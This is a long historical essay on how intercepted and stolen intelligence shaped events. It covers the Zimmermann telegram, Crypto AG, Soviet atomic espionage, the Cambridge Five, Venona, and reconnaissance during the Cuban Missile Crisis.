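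The United States declared war on 6 April. Germany's submarine campaign seems a stronger cause than the telegram, though popular accounts often give the telegram much of the credit. President Woodrow Wilson had broken off relations with Germany over the campaign before he saw the telegram, and German submarines sank several American ships in March. The historian Thomas Boghardt also plays down the telegram's effect, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his history of the affair. The United States would probably have entered the war that spring without the telegram, but it probably made war easier to accept for Americans who cared more about the Mexican border than about Atlantic shipping.

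### What disclosure cost

Ten years later, the British government was much less careful. In May 1927 about 200 police officers searched the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, for a missing British army manual. They found no evidence of subversion. Stanley Baldwin's government still wanted to break off relations with the Soviet Union, and justified doing so by quoting decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament and publishing them.

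In the usual account, the Soviet Union then protected its messages with one-time pads. A one-time pad works like the additive book that the Japanese navy used before Midway, except that the numbers are random and the clerk destroys each page after using it once. If the clerks follow the rules, codebreakers never get two messages with the same additive to compare, and they cannot break the cipher.

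Ferris thinks Baldwin's indiscretion gets too much of the blame. Britain had also expelled the Soviet trade delegation, which left far fewer Soviet telegrams in London to intercept. British codebreakers went on reading Soviet messages to and from China, Persia and Afghanistan until about 1933, which they could hardly have done if Moscow had secured all its ciphers in 1927. Even so, Baldwin chose both the disclosure and the expulsion.

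Another disclosure may have done more harm. In March 1927 German officials obtained some of the hundreds of Room 40 political decrypts that had leaked since the war. NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) describes captured documents showing that, within weeks, Germany began an urgent effort to improve its ciphers. One result was the plugboard version of Enigma. Germany may have had other reasons for the effort. The changes did not appear in German messages for years, so anyone checking the traffic soon after the disclosure would have concluded that it had done no damage.

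In a conversation some time after the London conference, MacDonald warned the American diplomat William Bullitt that Britain decoded every message to and from the American embassy. The Americans took the danger much more seriously before the next naval conference, in 1936.

Yardley's disclosure was deliberate. The State Department stopped funding his bureau in 1929. The usual explanation is that Henry Stimson, the new secretary of state, thought its work unethical, and he is famous for the remark, "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail". Yardley, however, came to believe that President Herbert Hoover had given the order. Losing the bureau's work did Stimson little harm at the London conference, because the British passed him many of their own conclusions without revealing the source.

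Yardley, now out of work, published *The American Black Chamber* in 1931, describing how his bureau had read Japan's instructions ten years earlier. The book was an international best seller. According to NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018), some countries changed their codes because of it, and the American government could not prosecute him because he had broken no law. In 1933 the government seized the manuscript of his second book, which contained many of the decoded Japanese messages.

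American codebreaking recovered from the damage, and the Americans were reading Magic well before Pearl Harbor. Ferris emphasises the political damage in Japan. In 1930 and 1931 the Japanese public learned that the Americans had read their delegation's telegrams at Washington and that foreign governments had put pressure on Tokyo during the London conference. This discredited the naval treaties and the liberal politicians who had accepted them. Ferris argues that the London treaty started a political crisis that led to the Pacific War. That attributes a lot to one treaty, since the Japanese navy already disliked the limits and the Depression was weakening liberal governments everywhere. But the risk he describes is real, because a treaty, unlike a victory in battle, lasts only while both sides are willing to keep it, and a side that feels cheated may not be.

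### Crypto AG

Each time a country changed its ciphers, foreign codebreakers had to start again. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, got around this by secretly buying Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, for $5.75 million. According to the National Security Archive, the United States then controlled almost everything the company did, including whom it hired and which countries it tried to sell to. It also had the company weaken the ciphers so that American and German codebreakers could read them.

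More than 100 countries bought the machines, and many of them trusted the company partly because Switzerland was neutral. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious and never bought any. Miller (2020) used internal CIA and BND histories to expose the operation in the *Washington Post* article *The intelligence coup of the century*.

The NSA divided its work into the Soviet Union, Asia and everywhere else. By the early 1980s, more than half of the intelligence from "everywhere else" came through Crypto machines, according to The News' reprint of *The intelligence coup of the century*. According to the National Security Archive, the Americans read more than 19,000 encrypted messages during the Iran–Iraq War and passed Argentine messages to Britain during the Falklands War.

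The clearest example of codebreaking in a negotiation is the Camp David meeting of September 1978, where President Jimmy Carter tried to arrange peace between Egypt and Israel. NSA monitored messages between the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, and his government in Cairo. A mediator who knows what one side will accept can avoid proposing terms it is sure to reject, and Carter also had the advantage of being the host. Published accounts describe what NSA collected but do not show that Carter changed a proposal because of it, so how much the decrypts contributed to the agreement is unknown.

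Reading Iran's messages did not solve Carter's next crisis. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Americans could monitor Iranian communications through the Crypto machines, but Carter had no easy way to force the hostages' release, and Iran held them for 444 days. He was in much the same position as the government with no other harbour, which may have to pay the asking price even if it knows the owner's minimum.

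## Soviet espionage on the atomic bomb and on Western governments

Between 1941 and 1951, Soviet agents in London, Washington and the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, told Moscow how to build an atomic bomb and what the British and American governments intended. They could copy whole documents, including many that codebreakers could not have read because nobody would have sent them by radio. Soviet physicists could check the information about the bomb by calculation and experiment, but Stalin had no comparable way to check the political information.

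### The first reports of a British bomb

The MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow in October 1941, almost certainly through John Cairncross, private secretary to the minister Lord Hankey. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), gives two reasons why the report led to no action. The German army was approaching Moscow, so a weapon that was years away seemed unimportant. Beria, the head of the security police, also thought the material from London was so good that it might be a trap.

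The physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Rudolf Peierls, whose memorandum with Otto Frisch had started the British project, reviewed Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books and thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. But reports of German research were arriving too, and in September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible.

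Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, saw the MAUD report that autumn. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Even so, the project had only about twenty physicists during the war. A February 1943 progress report, published by the Wilson Center, shows that an apparatus for separating uranium that was due on 1 January existed only as a draft. In September 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that the work remained "completely unsatisfactory" despite the colossal effort abroad (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). Soviet leaders had by then known about that effort for three years, but they did not make the bomb a priority until the Americans had used one.

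### Fuchs, Hall and the plutonium bomb

The most valuable atomic spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain and went to Los Alamos with the British team. He gave information to Harry Gold, an American chemist who worked as a Soviet courier. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In September he reported how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

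Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered to spy while on leave in New York in October 1944, when he was about 19. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* describes his reports as an independent check on those from Fuchs. Freethought Blogs' *History is not known until the bodies are buried* (2020) names two more Soviet agents at the laboratory, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Security officers there listened to telephone calls and read the mail, but Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, points out that they caught no spies.

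Fuchs's information helped with a problem peculiar to plutonium. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, and chemists can then separate it, which is easier than separating two isotopes of uranium. But some plutonium atoms split on their own and release neutrons. If the pieces of a bomb come together too slowly, these neutrons start the chain reaction early and the bomb blows itself apart before most of the plutonium has split. The Americans solved this by implosion, surrounding a ball of plutonium with explosives whose shock wave squeezed it from every side at once. Kurchatov learned from the spies about both the problem and the American solution.

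He could not tell most of his colleagues that he had this information, but he could compare their results with American ones and steer them away from methods that had failed. In a letter quoted by Carnegie Corporation (1995), he wrote to the official Mikhail Pervukhin that espionage had let the project "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, told Higgins in an interview for *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb* that his team had sketches from the American plans, including a cross-section, but not all the calculations. They repeated all the sums themselves in case the plans were disinformation. They already had their own design and did not want to give it up, but they copied the American bomb because it had worked. Pyotr Kapitsa, the most eminent Soviet physicist, wrote to Stalin that the American way was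 long and expensive and that Soviet scientists should find their own. He lost the directorship of his institute.

The copy exploded on 29 August 1949 with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Two years later Khariton's laboratory tested its own design, which he said was much smaller and twice as powerful. Espionage had therefore given Stalin a worse bomb than his scientists later designed, but a more reliable one. The scientists had good reason to value reliability, because officials had a list of project leaders to arrest if the test failed.

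Checking the stolen material was sensible, since some of it was wrong. Fuchs also passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but they were misleading, and Soviet physicists had to work out a different design.

### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb program are between six months and two years. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014) gives that range for Soviet spying as a whole, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives it for Fuchs alone. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports an interview in which Flerov said the spies had saved one or two years at most. Khariton said two or three.

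The participants had reputations to protect. In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed much of the credit for the bomb, which infuriated the physicists. Khariton and Smirnov argued in *The Khariton version* that Soviet physicists, not spies, were responsible for it. Khariton's figure of two or three years is therefore surprisingly generous to the spies. However, a senior Russian intelligence official also insisted that the physicists had done most of the work, according to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*.

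The project's schedule helps to explain why the saving was not larger. A test needs both a design and enough plutonium, so it cannot happen until the later of the two is ready:

Test date = max(design ready, plutonium ready)

Beria had a detailed plan of the American bomb by October 1945, but the reactor that made the plutonium did not start until June 1948 and then had technical trouble. Without the plan, Khariton's team would have had more than three years to design a bomb while others built the reactor. If they had finished by August 1949, the stolen design would have saved no time. If they had needed until 1951, when they tested their own design, it would have saved two years. They might well have finished before 1951, because in reality they spent years on the copy first. Espionage also helped Kurchatov choose among methods, including for the reactors, so without it the plutonium would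 probably have come somewhat later too.

The shortage of uranium was even more basic, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Earlier that year, Khariton and a colleague had searched occupied Germany and found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor, about as much time as many historians think all the spies saved. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in the mountains of eastern Germany.

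By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet atomic project. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union, over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in laboratories and plants. Many of the miners and builders were prisoners. Stalin ordered this effort after Hiroshima showed that atomic bombs worked. After the bombing, the American government also published an account of its own project, the Smyth Report, which helped Soviet scientists choose methods.

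Britain's bomb project drew on scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, who led the physics department at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, until his arrest. It still took five years and nine months from the decision to build a bomb to the first test. The Soviet Union, though devastated by the war, took four years from the start of its crash programme. How much labour and money a government committed seems to have mattered at least as much as how much it knew at the start.

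### The Cambridge spies

Cairncross was one of five Soviet agents from Cambridge University, along with Kim Philby, Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean and Anthony Blunt. Soviet intelligence recruited them in the 1930s and told them to hide their communism and find government jobs. Maclean became a diplomat and worked at the embassy in Washington from 1944. Burgess worked for the BBC and the Foreign Office. Blunt joined MI5, the domestic security service, and Philby joined MI6, the foreign intelligence service, which put him in charge of countering Soviet espionage. Dunton's *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* says that the five worked largely independently, although they are usually called a spy ring.

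According to The Critic's *Infamous five* (2026), a review of Antonia Senior's book *Stalin's Apostles*, the Cambridge Five had access to almost all of the War Cabinet's minutes, Churchill's private correspondence with Roosevelt from 1944, British plans for a war with the Soviet Union, and the early plans for NATO. Britain gave Moscow only disguised summaries of Ultra, but Cairncross, who spent part of the war at Bletchley Park, supplied the decrypts themselves. He hid some of them in his trousers and handed them over at the nearby railway station. Alfred Searls, reviewing the same book for Northern Soul, says Cairncross supplied 5,832 documents in total, and that Maclean sent so many secret papers from Washington that the Soviets could not read them all.

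In 1942 and 1943 Moscow seriously suspected that all five were working for the British. According to an account quoted in Spartacus Educational's *John Cairncross*, the quality, quantity and consistency of their reports made Moscow suspicious. The suspicion was wrong but not absurd, because the British were using captured German spies to deceive Germany in just this way. A good deception contains a great deal of accurate information, so Moscow could not prove the men's loyalty by confirming that their reports were true, however many they sent.

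The suspicion made the documents less valuable while it lasted, but Stalin had other sources. The Conversation's *How Moscow's man in Westminster charmed Churchill out of Britain's wartime secrets* argues that British politicians told Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador, so much in open conversation that his reports were more reliable and informative than the spies' documents. This comparison probably undervalues the spies, because stolen documents may contain what politicians meant to hide from an ambassador.

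Recent evidence has revealed more about the spies' lives and victims than about how Stalin used their reports. In January 2025 the British National Archives released more than a hundred MI5 files, including confessions by Philby, Blunt and Cairncross. In January 1963 Philby claimed he had stopped spying in 1946, but admitted he had told Moscow about Konstantin Volkov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Turkey who tried to defect to Britain in 1945. Soviet agents seized Volkov and his wife and took them to Moscow, where they were executed.

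Senior used these files and archives in Lithuania, Albania and Poland. Her book follows the agents whom Britain and the United States sent into Eastern Europe after the war to support resistance to Soviet rule. Philby betrayed them, and many died. The Critic's reviewer thinks the operations would very probably have achieved little anyway. *Four Books on the Cambridge Five* (coldspur, 2026) adds that the Albanian government had infiltrated the groups sent there so thoroughly that they would have failed even if Philby had not betrayed them.

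coldspur also raises a more general difficulty with judging the spies' effect. Apart from some glimpses in decrypted Soviet messages, nobody knows how many of the documents Soviet officials translated and trusted, how many reached Stalin, or which ones changed a decision. British files cannot answer this, because they record what the spies gave away and not how Moscow used it.

### Tehran and Yalta

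Stalin met Roosevelt and Churchill at Tehran in November 1943 and at Yalta in February 1945. His agents had supplied Western papers beforehand, and Soviet staff bugged Roosevelt's rooms at both conferences. Nick Fishwick, reviewing Senior's book, subtitled *The Cambridge Five and the Making of the Soviet Empire*, for The Cipher Brief, agrees that the spies helped Stalin understand his allies' positions and exploit the differences between them.

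Gill Bennett, a former British government historian, describes the bugging at Yalta in History of Government's *What's the Context?* (2015). Churchill's daughter Sarah remarked in the British quarters that lemon juice went well with caviar, and a lemon tree full of fruit appeared overnight. The British were hardly surprised, as officials had already warned Churchill that he could not receive Ultra there. The bugs probably revealed less than they would have in a place the guests trusted, because people who expect microphones can keep some of their secrets.

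The Red Army strengthened Stalin's position much more than his spies could. By the time of Yalta it held most of Poland and was about 40 miles from Berlin. Early in 1942 Churchill was outraged at the idea of letting Stalin keep eastern Poland, but at Tehran he agreed to it. The historian Andrew Roberts, in *The changing treatment of Stalin*, attributes this change "solely" to the Red Army's recovery. Several of the decisions at Yalta, including those on Poland's frontiers, put earlier agreements into effect.

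In the example of the naval harbour, knowing the owner's lowest price was valuable because the buyer needed the owner's consent. Stalin did not need British or American consent to control Poland. At Yalta he promised free elections in Eastern Europe, and he later broke the promise. Britain and the United States could not have enforced it without going to war.

Espionage could help Stalin more when the Americans wanted something from him. Roosevelt wanted the Soviet Union to join the war against Japan, because his military advisers thought that victory might take another 18 months and nobody yet knew whether the atomic bomb would work. In return he agreed to give Stalin southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands. If Stalin knew how badly Roosevelt wanted Soviet help, he could demand more for it. But the Americans had made their wish fairly obvious, so he might have asked for the same territory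 without any spies.

Stalin had told the British in 1939 and again in 1941 that he meant to recover or control the lands of the old Russian Empire. Knowing this gave Churchill little advantage because he had hardly anything to bargain with. Bennett also thinks that the spies' reports made Stalin more suspicious of his allies. If so, even accurate reports may have made cooperation harder.

### Stalin's judgment and the Korean War

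Those who doubt that political espionage changed much point to how Stalin used it. According to *Theory of Soviet Intelligence*, he was "his own intelligence boss" and told his services to avoid hypotheses and get inside foreign governments' vaults. He interpreted the stolen documents himself, as he had the warnings of a German invasion in 1941. The documents could show him what Western officials had proposed, but nobody near him could safely tell him that he had misunderstood them.

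Stalin could not use what he learned about the plans for NATO to stop the alliance. Maclean was so well placed during the secret talks of March 1948 that Senior thinks Moscow may have known more about them than the Foreign Office did. Advance knowledge gave Stalin time to prepare, but he had nothing to offer or threaten that would have kept the Western governments from founding the alliance in April 1949.

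The atomic secrets may have mattered more. Holloway argues that in 1945 Stalin did not expect a war soon, but feared that the United States would use its monopoly of the bomb to dictate the postwar settlement. An earlier Soviet bomb ended that monopoly sooner, and may also have made Stalin more willing to take risks. In 1949 he refused to let Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, invade South Korea, but he agreed in early 1950, a few months after the Soviet test. If espionage saved the Soviets at least a year, without it Stalin would have had to make that decision before testing a bomb.

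The timing fits, but American troops had also left South Korea by the middle of 1949, and the communists had won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Stalin had few atomic bombs, if any. Khariton suggested that a plutonium shortage left the Soviet Union with none between the tests of 1949 and 1951. American leaders could not be sure of this, so the first test could still have made them more cautious, and Stalin may have counted on that. But he kept Soviet ground troops out of Korea, which suggests that he still feared a direct war with the United States. The bomb probably gave him some extra confidence, but there is no good evidence that he would have refused Kim again without it.

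### Venona

The Soviet networks lost much of their value because of a mistake by Soviet cipher clerks. Moscow's agents sent some of their reports by telegram, enciphered with one-time pads, but during the war the Soviet Union issued some pad pages twice. American codebreakers could then compare messages, as they had done with the Japanese naval code, and slowly recover parts of them.

The US Army began this work, later called Venona, in February 1943 and decrypted its first message in 1946. RealClearHistory's *Venona's Revelation of Soviet Spy Ring* (2019) reports that the codebreakers had read parts of nearly 3,000 telegrams by the time the work ended in 1980. The messages used cover names, so investigators had to match details such as a journey or a job to a real person. They identified Fuchs in 1949. He confessed, and in March 1950 a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Other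 decrypts led investigators to Gold, Greenglass, and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

The decrypted Soviet messages also revealed that someone had spied inside the British embassy in Washington during the war. Investigators did not identify the spy as Maclean until 1951. By then MI6 had made Philby its representative in Washington, where he could follow the search. Ericson (2026), in *The Cambridge Spy Ring*, says that Philby told Moscow how close the Americans were to finding Maclean and that it needed to change its codes. New codes could protect future messages, but the Americans had copies of the old messages and could keep working on them for decades.

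Maclean and Burgess left England just before midnight on 25 May 1951. King's College London's *How a poorly drafted telegram spelled the decline and fall* attributes the timing to Philby's misunderstanding of a telegram. He thought MI5 would question Maclean soon after 23 May, but it had provisionally chosen 19 June. Burgess's disappearance was especially damaging because he had been living in Philby's house. MI6 recalled Philby and dismissed him, and Blunt and Cairncross stopped working for Moscow at about the same time.

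None of the five went to prison. The best evidence against them came from intercepted messages, which prosecutors could not use in court without revealing the source. The Americans kept that source, Venona, secret until 1995. Philby escaped to Moscow in 1963. Blunt confessed the next year in return for immunity and remained Surveyor of the Queen's Pictures until 1972.

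## Aerial reconnaissance and decision time in the Cuban Missile Crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed medium-range nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly brought to Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had hoped to have them ready before the Americans found out. President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and announced the discovery on 22 October, so he had almost a week to decide what to do before Khrushchev knew they had been found.

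### The September estimate

Soviet arms shipments to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The analysts concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's communist government from an American attack. They recognized that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but thought that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and that even a submarine base was more likely.

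Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, later defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He wrote that observers in Cuba had supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the discovery, but the CIA's inspector general could connect only eight of them with the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts pause, but none of those had arrived by 19 September, the date of the estimate. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. Without direct evidence, the analysts relied on how cautiously the Soviets had behaved before. They assumed that Khrushchev knew how strongly Americans felt about Castro and would not take such a risk.

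Smith (2007) objects in *The Perils of Analysis* that nobody seems to have tested that assumption. The analysts tried to think like Soviet leaders, but they imagined a leader who thought essentially like a Western politician. Brenner (2026) adds in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that an AI system trained only on past cases would tend to make the same mistake.

Kent's defence justifies the forecast better than it justifies the government's response. Missiles may well have been unlikely on the evidence available on 19 September. But the harm from missing them would have been enormous, so even a small chance justified looking harder, just as a small chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor could have justified an alert. Kent disliked estimates that assumed the worst, because readers either panic or stop listening. Sending an aircraft to check avoids both problems, but the government had just made such flights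 harder.

### McCone and the gap in the flights

John McCone, the director of the CIA, had suspected since August that the Soviets would put offensive missiles in Cuba, because he thought Khrushchev was behind in the nuclear arms race and would want to catch up. On 29 August a U-2 photographed a site for SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles, the type that had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. McCone concluded that the Soviets meant to stop American aircraft from seeing something. According to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, he was partly right for the wrong reason, because the SA-2s were actually there to protect the nuclear missiles against air attack.

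McCone had trouble persuading anyone. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and he had suggested faking an attack on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. He then married and spent most of September on his honeymoon in France.

U-2s normally flew the length of Cuba and back twice a month. On 30 August a U-2 on another mission strayed into Soviet airspace, and on 9 September one was lost over China. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, feared that losing one over Cuba would cause an international uproar and increase domestic pressure to invade. On 10 September he and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, got the CIA to replace its next long flight with four short ones. Two would stay outside Cuban airspace, and two would cross only small parts of central and eastern Cuba.

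Weather added to the delay. The CIA usually cancelled a flight if forecasters expected clouds to cover more than a quarter of the sky, so the four flights took until 7 October. Missile equipment reached San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, on 17 or 18 September, but the Americans did not photograph it for almost a month.

Reports from people on the ground could not make up for the missing photographs, because the CIA had stopped circulating raw reports about the buildup unless photographs confirmed them. With no flights over western Cuba, nobody could confirm the most important reports. In an internal review released by the National Security Archive, CIA officials concluded that the ban on circulating unconfirmed reports had prolonged the scepticism until the last moment.

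A Cuban agent reported secret work, apparently involving missiles, near San Cristóbal and gave the area's coordinates. Two refugees had separately seen large missiles heading west from Havana. On 4 October McCone used a map of the unphotographed areas to argue for more flights. Five days later Kennedy approved a single short flight over the west, although a CIA office put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. The flight's route included San Cristóbal, but McCone, who wanted the restrictions lifted in any case, later denied that suspected missiles there were the reason for it.

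### Reading the photographs

The U-2 took 928 photographs in six minutes. NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that eight cans of film reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington on the morning of 15 October. By four that afternoon, the center's analysts had identified medium-range missiles.

Arthur Lundahl, the head of the centre, and Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist, briefed Kennedy the next day. The transcript in the JFK Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) shows how they reasoned. The photographs showed canvas-covered objects, each 67 feet long, on trailers. The Americans knew of two Soviet missiles of about this size from equipment paraded in Moscow and other evidence. The SS-3 was 68 feet long and could fly about 700 miles. The SS-4 was 73 feet long, or four or five feet shorter without its nose cone, and could fly about 1,100 miles. A 67-foot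 object could therefore be either a complete SS-3 or an SS-4 without its nose cone.

By the evening, McCone's deputy, General Marshall Carter, favoured the longer-range missile. The photographs showed no sign of the radar or liquid-oxygen equipment that the shorter-range one needed. The launchers also stood four in a line, as they did at similar sites in the Soviet Union.

Bundy asked how anyone could be sure what a particular Soviet missile could do. In the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Carter mentions Soviet test firings, comparisons with American missiles, and a source called IRONBARK. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had spent part of the day trying and failing to prove that the missiles in Cuba were not medium-range.

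IRONBARK was the code word for material from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence (the GRU) who had volunteered to spy for the West in 1960. The CIA historian Ben Fischer told Spyscape's *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Penkovsky had supplied an operating manual for the SS-4. Fischer also pointed out that only a few top officials in Moscow knew of the Cuban plan, which may be why Penkovsky gave no warning of it. The Soviets arrested him on 22 October and later executed him.

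Kennedy needed to know how soon the missiles could fire, but a photograph showed only what was at a site on one day. The manual described the steps a crew had to follow, so analysts could work out which ones remained. Duns, in *The Slow Drip Of History*, quotes Ray Cline, a senior CIA analyst, as saying that Penkovsky's material let the agency follow the progress of the missiles "by the hour".

Estimates of when the Soviet missiles in Cuba would be ready changed a good deal within days. On 16 October Carter thought that the sites would be fully operational within two weeks, though one missile might be ready much sooner. By 20 October, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), sixteen missiles could be fired about 18 hours after an order. New photographs probably account for much of the change. Penkovsky's documents made the photographs easier to interpret, but Carter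 named them as only one of several sources, and nobody has shown how far off the estimates would have been without them.

### From an air strike to a blockade

Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings, so historians can follow the debate closely. On the morning of 16 October, Rusk described two broad choices, a quick air strike or a public campaign to make the Soviets back down. McNamara insisted that any strike had to come before the missiles were operational, because nobody could promise to destroy them all before a crew fired one. The JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* quotes Kennedy near the end of the meeting as saying "we're going to take out these, uh, missiles". He had not decided whether to bomb airfields as well, or whether to invade.

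That evening McNamara raised another possibility, a naval blockade to keep out more weapons, combined with open surveillance of the island. The military chiefs had decided they would rather do nothing than attack only the missiles, which made the small strike Kennedy had in mind much harder to order.

By 20 October the planned strike had grown to 800 flights. McNamara expected it to kill several thousand Russians and destroy at most two-thirds of the missiles. He wanted a blockade followed by negotiation, in which the United States would have to make concessions. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets hid them. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, suggested starting with a blockade and bombing only if work on the sites continued. That way, he said, the United States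 would avoid launching a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. The president chose the blockade, but told the military to be ready for an air strike within a few days.

The records are good evidence that the delay mattered. If Kennedy had had to decide on the first morning, he would probably have ordered an attack. It is less clear that he needed all six days. The idea of a blockade had come up by the first evening, and he might have been persuaded to choose it by the 18th. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because McNamara's plan on the 16th allowed for a strike no earlier than Saturday the 20th, although he said one was possible within hours in an emergency. Several advisers, including Bundy and Taylor, still supported an air strike on the 20th.

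The delay depended on secrecy. Any official who noticed the meetings was to be told they were about the budget. McNamara guessed on the first day that the news would reach Congress or the press within about a week, and by the 20th reporters were pressing hard. Once the public knew, Kennedy would have had to respond at once, and Khrushchev could have moved first.

### Whether the date of discovery mattered

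The historian Raymond Garthoff, whom Holland quotes, thinks that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland replies that it makes more sense to ask what would have happened if the Americans had found them later. Only seven to ten days later, they would have found missiles that were already able to fire. Holland thinks this would have made it much harder for Kennedy to show restraint, and might have forced him to accept worse terms.

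Discovering the missiles later seems more likely to have made Kennedy cautious than to have pushed him into an attack, though it might have left him with less to bargain with. He chose the blockade on 20 October even after hearing that sixteen missiles were ready. McNamara had said on the 16th that he would strongly oppose an air strike if he saw a warhead at a working launcher.

Garthoff is probably right about early October, but a discovery in September could have made a large difference. The first nuclear warheads did not reach Cuba until 4 October. If a U-2 had photographed San Cristóbal around 20 September and Kennedy had taken a week to decide, a blockade might have kept all the warheads out. The margin would have been small, and cloud could easily have eliminated it. McCone himself later testified that earlier photographs would probably not have been clear enough, although by then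 he was helping the administration to play down the gap.

### What Washington did not know

The Americans had excellent photographs of the missile sites but knew little about what else was on the island. The table compares what officials believed during the crisis with Soviet records published by the National Security Archive (2013).

| | American view in October 1962 | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
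| Soviet personnel in Cuba | 6,000 to 8,000 | Almost 43,000 |
| Warheads for the SS-4 missiles | Assumed present but never found | 36 |
| Warheads for short-range weapons | Thought unlikely | 98 |
| Nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines | Not known | 4 |

The 98 short-range, or tactical, warheads were for use against an invasion. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of about 111 miles, twelve were for Luna battlefield rockets, and six were bombs for aircraft. Soviet troops were still unloading some of them on the nights of 26 to 28 October, after the blockade had begun.

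American analysts saw Luna launchers in photographs from 25 October. They knew the launchers could fire either nuclear or conventional warheads, but discounted the nuclear possibility. They mistook the cruise missiles for a non-nuclear type used in coastal defence. Kennedy repeatedly asked where the warheads for the larger missiles were. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, the photo-interpreters eventually chose the wrong place, a guarded site near the port of Mariel.

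McNamara said that troops could land about seven days after the first air strike. The chiefs wanted to strike on Tuesday 23 October, so an invasion would probably have begun around the 30th. The Pentagon estimated 18,500 American casualties if the Soviets used no nuclear weapons.

Whether Soviet forces in Cuba would have used their nuclear weapons depends partly on what their commanders were allowed to do. They apparently could not fire the medium-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but they could fire the tactical weapons. A draft order of 8 September 1962 would have let them use the tactical weapons against an invasion if they lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it, but General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the operation, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given the same permission orally.

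Soviet forces might have used tactical nuclear weapons against a landing, but the National Security Archive is too confident in concluding that they almost certainly would have. On 22 October Malinovsky ordered his forces to prepare to resist an invasion, but excluded the nuclear warheads. On the 27th he categorically forbade their use without an order from Moscow. But Moscow sent these orders before any bombs had fallen. After a week of air attacks, with thousands of Russians dead and communications perhaps cut, a local commander might have acted alone, or Khrushchev might have changed the order.

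The risk certainly made an invasion a far worse choice than it looked in Washington. A single nuclear cruise missile could have destroyed the base at Guantánamo. Kennedy would then have been under great pressure to respond with nuclear weapons, though a general nuclear war would not have been inevitable. His advisers mostly argued about missiles that might survive an air strike, Soviet retaliation in Berlin, and how an attack would look to America's allies. They avoided an invasion without knowing about this danger, which was one of the best reasons against it. The blockade also had a hidden danger, because it brought American warships close to submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes.

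### Why Khrushchev withdrew the missiles

On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. American military strength was a major reason. The United States had many more nuclear weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviets had that could reach America. Its advantage was even greater around Cuba, where the Air Force alone could fly more than 700 attack missions a day. American analysts predicted that the Soviets would not use force to break a blockade, and by 25 October ships carrying missiles had started to turn back.

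If Kennedy had learned of the missiles in December, the same forces could have achieved less. On 20 October his advisers expected about fifty missiles to be operational by mid-December. The blockade stopped the SS-5 missiles, which had twice the range of the SS-4s and whose warheads were already in Cuba. Early discovery therefore limited what Khrushchev had in Cuba when the bargaining began.

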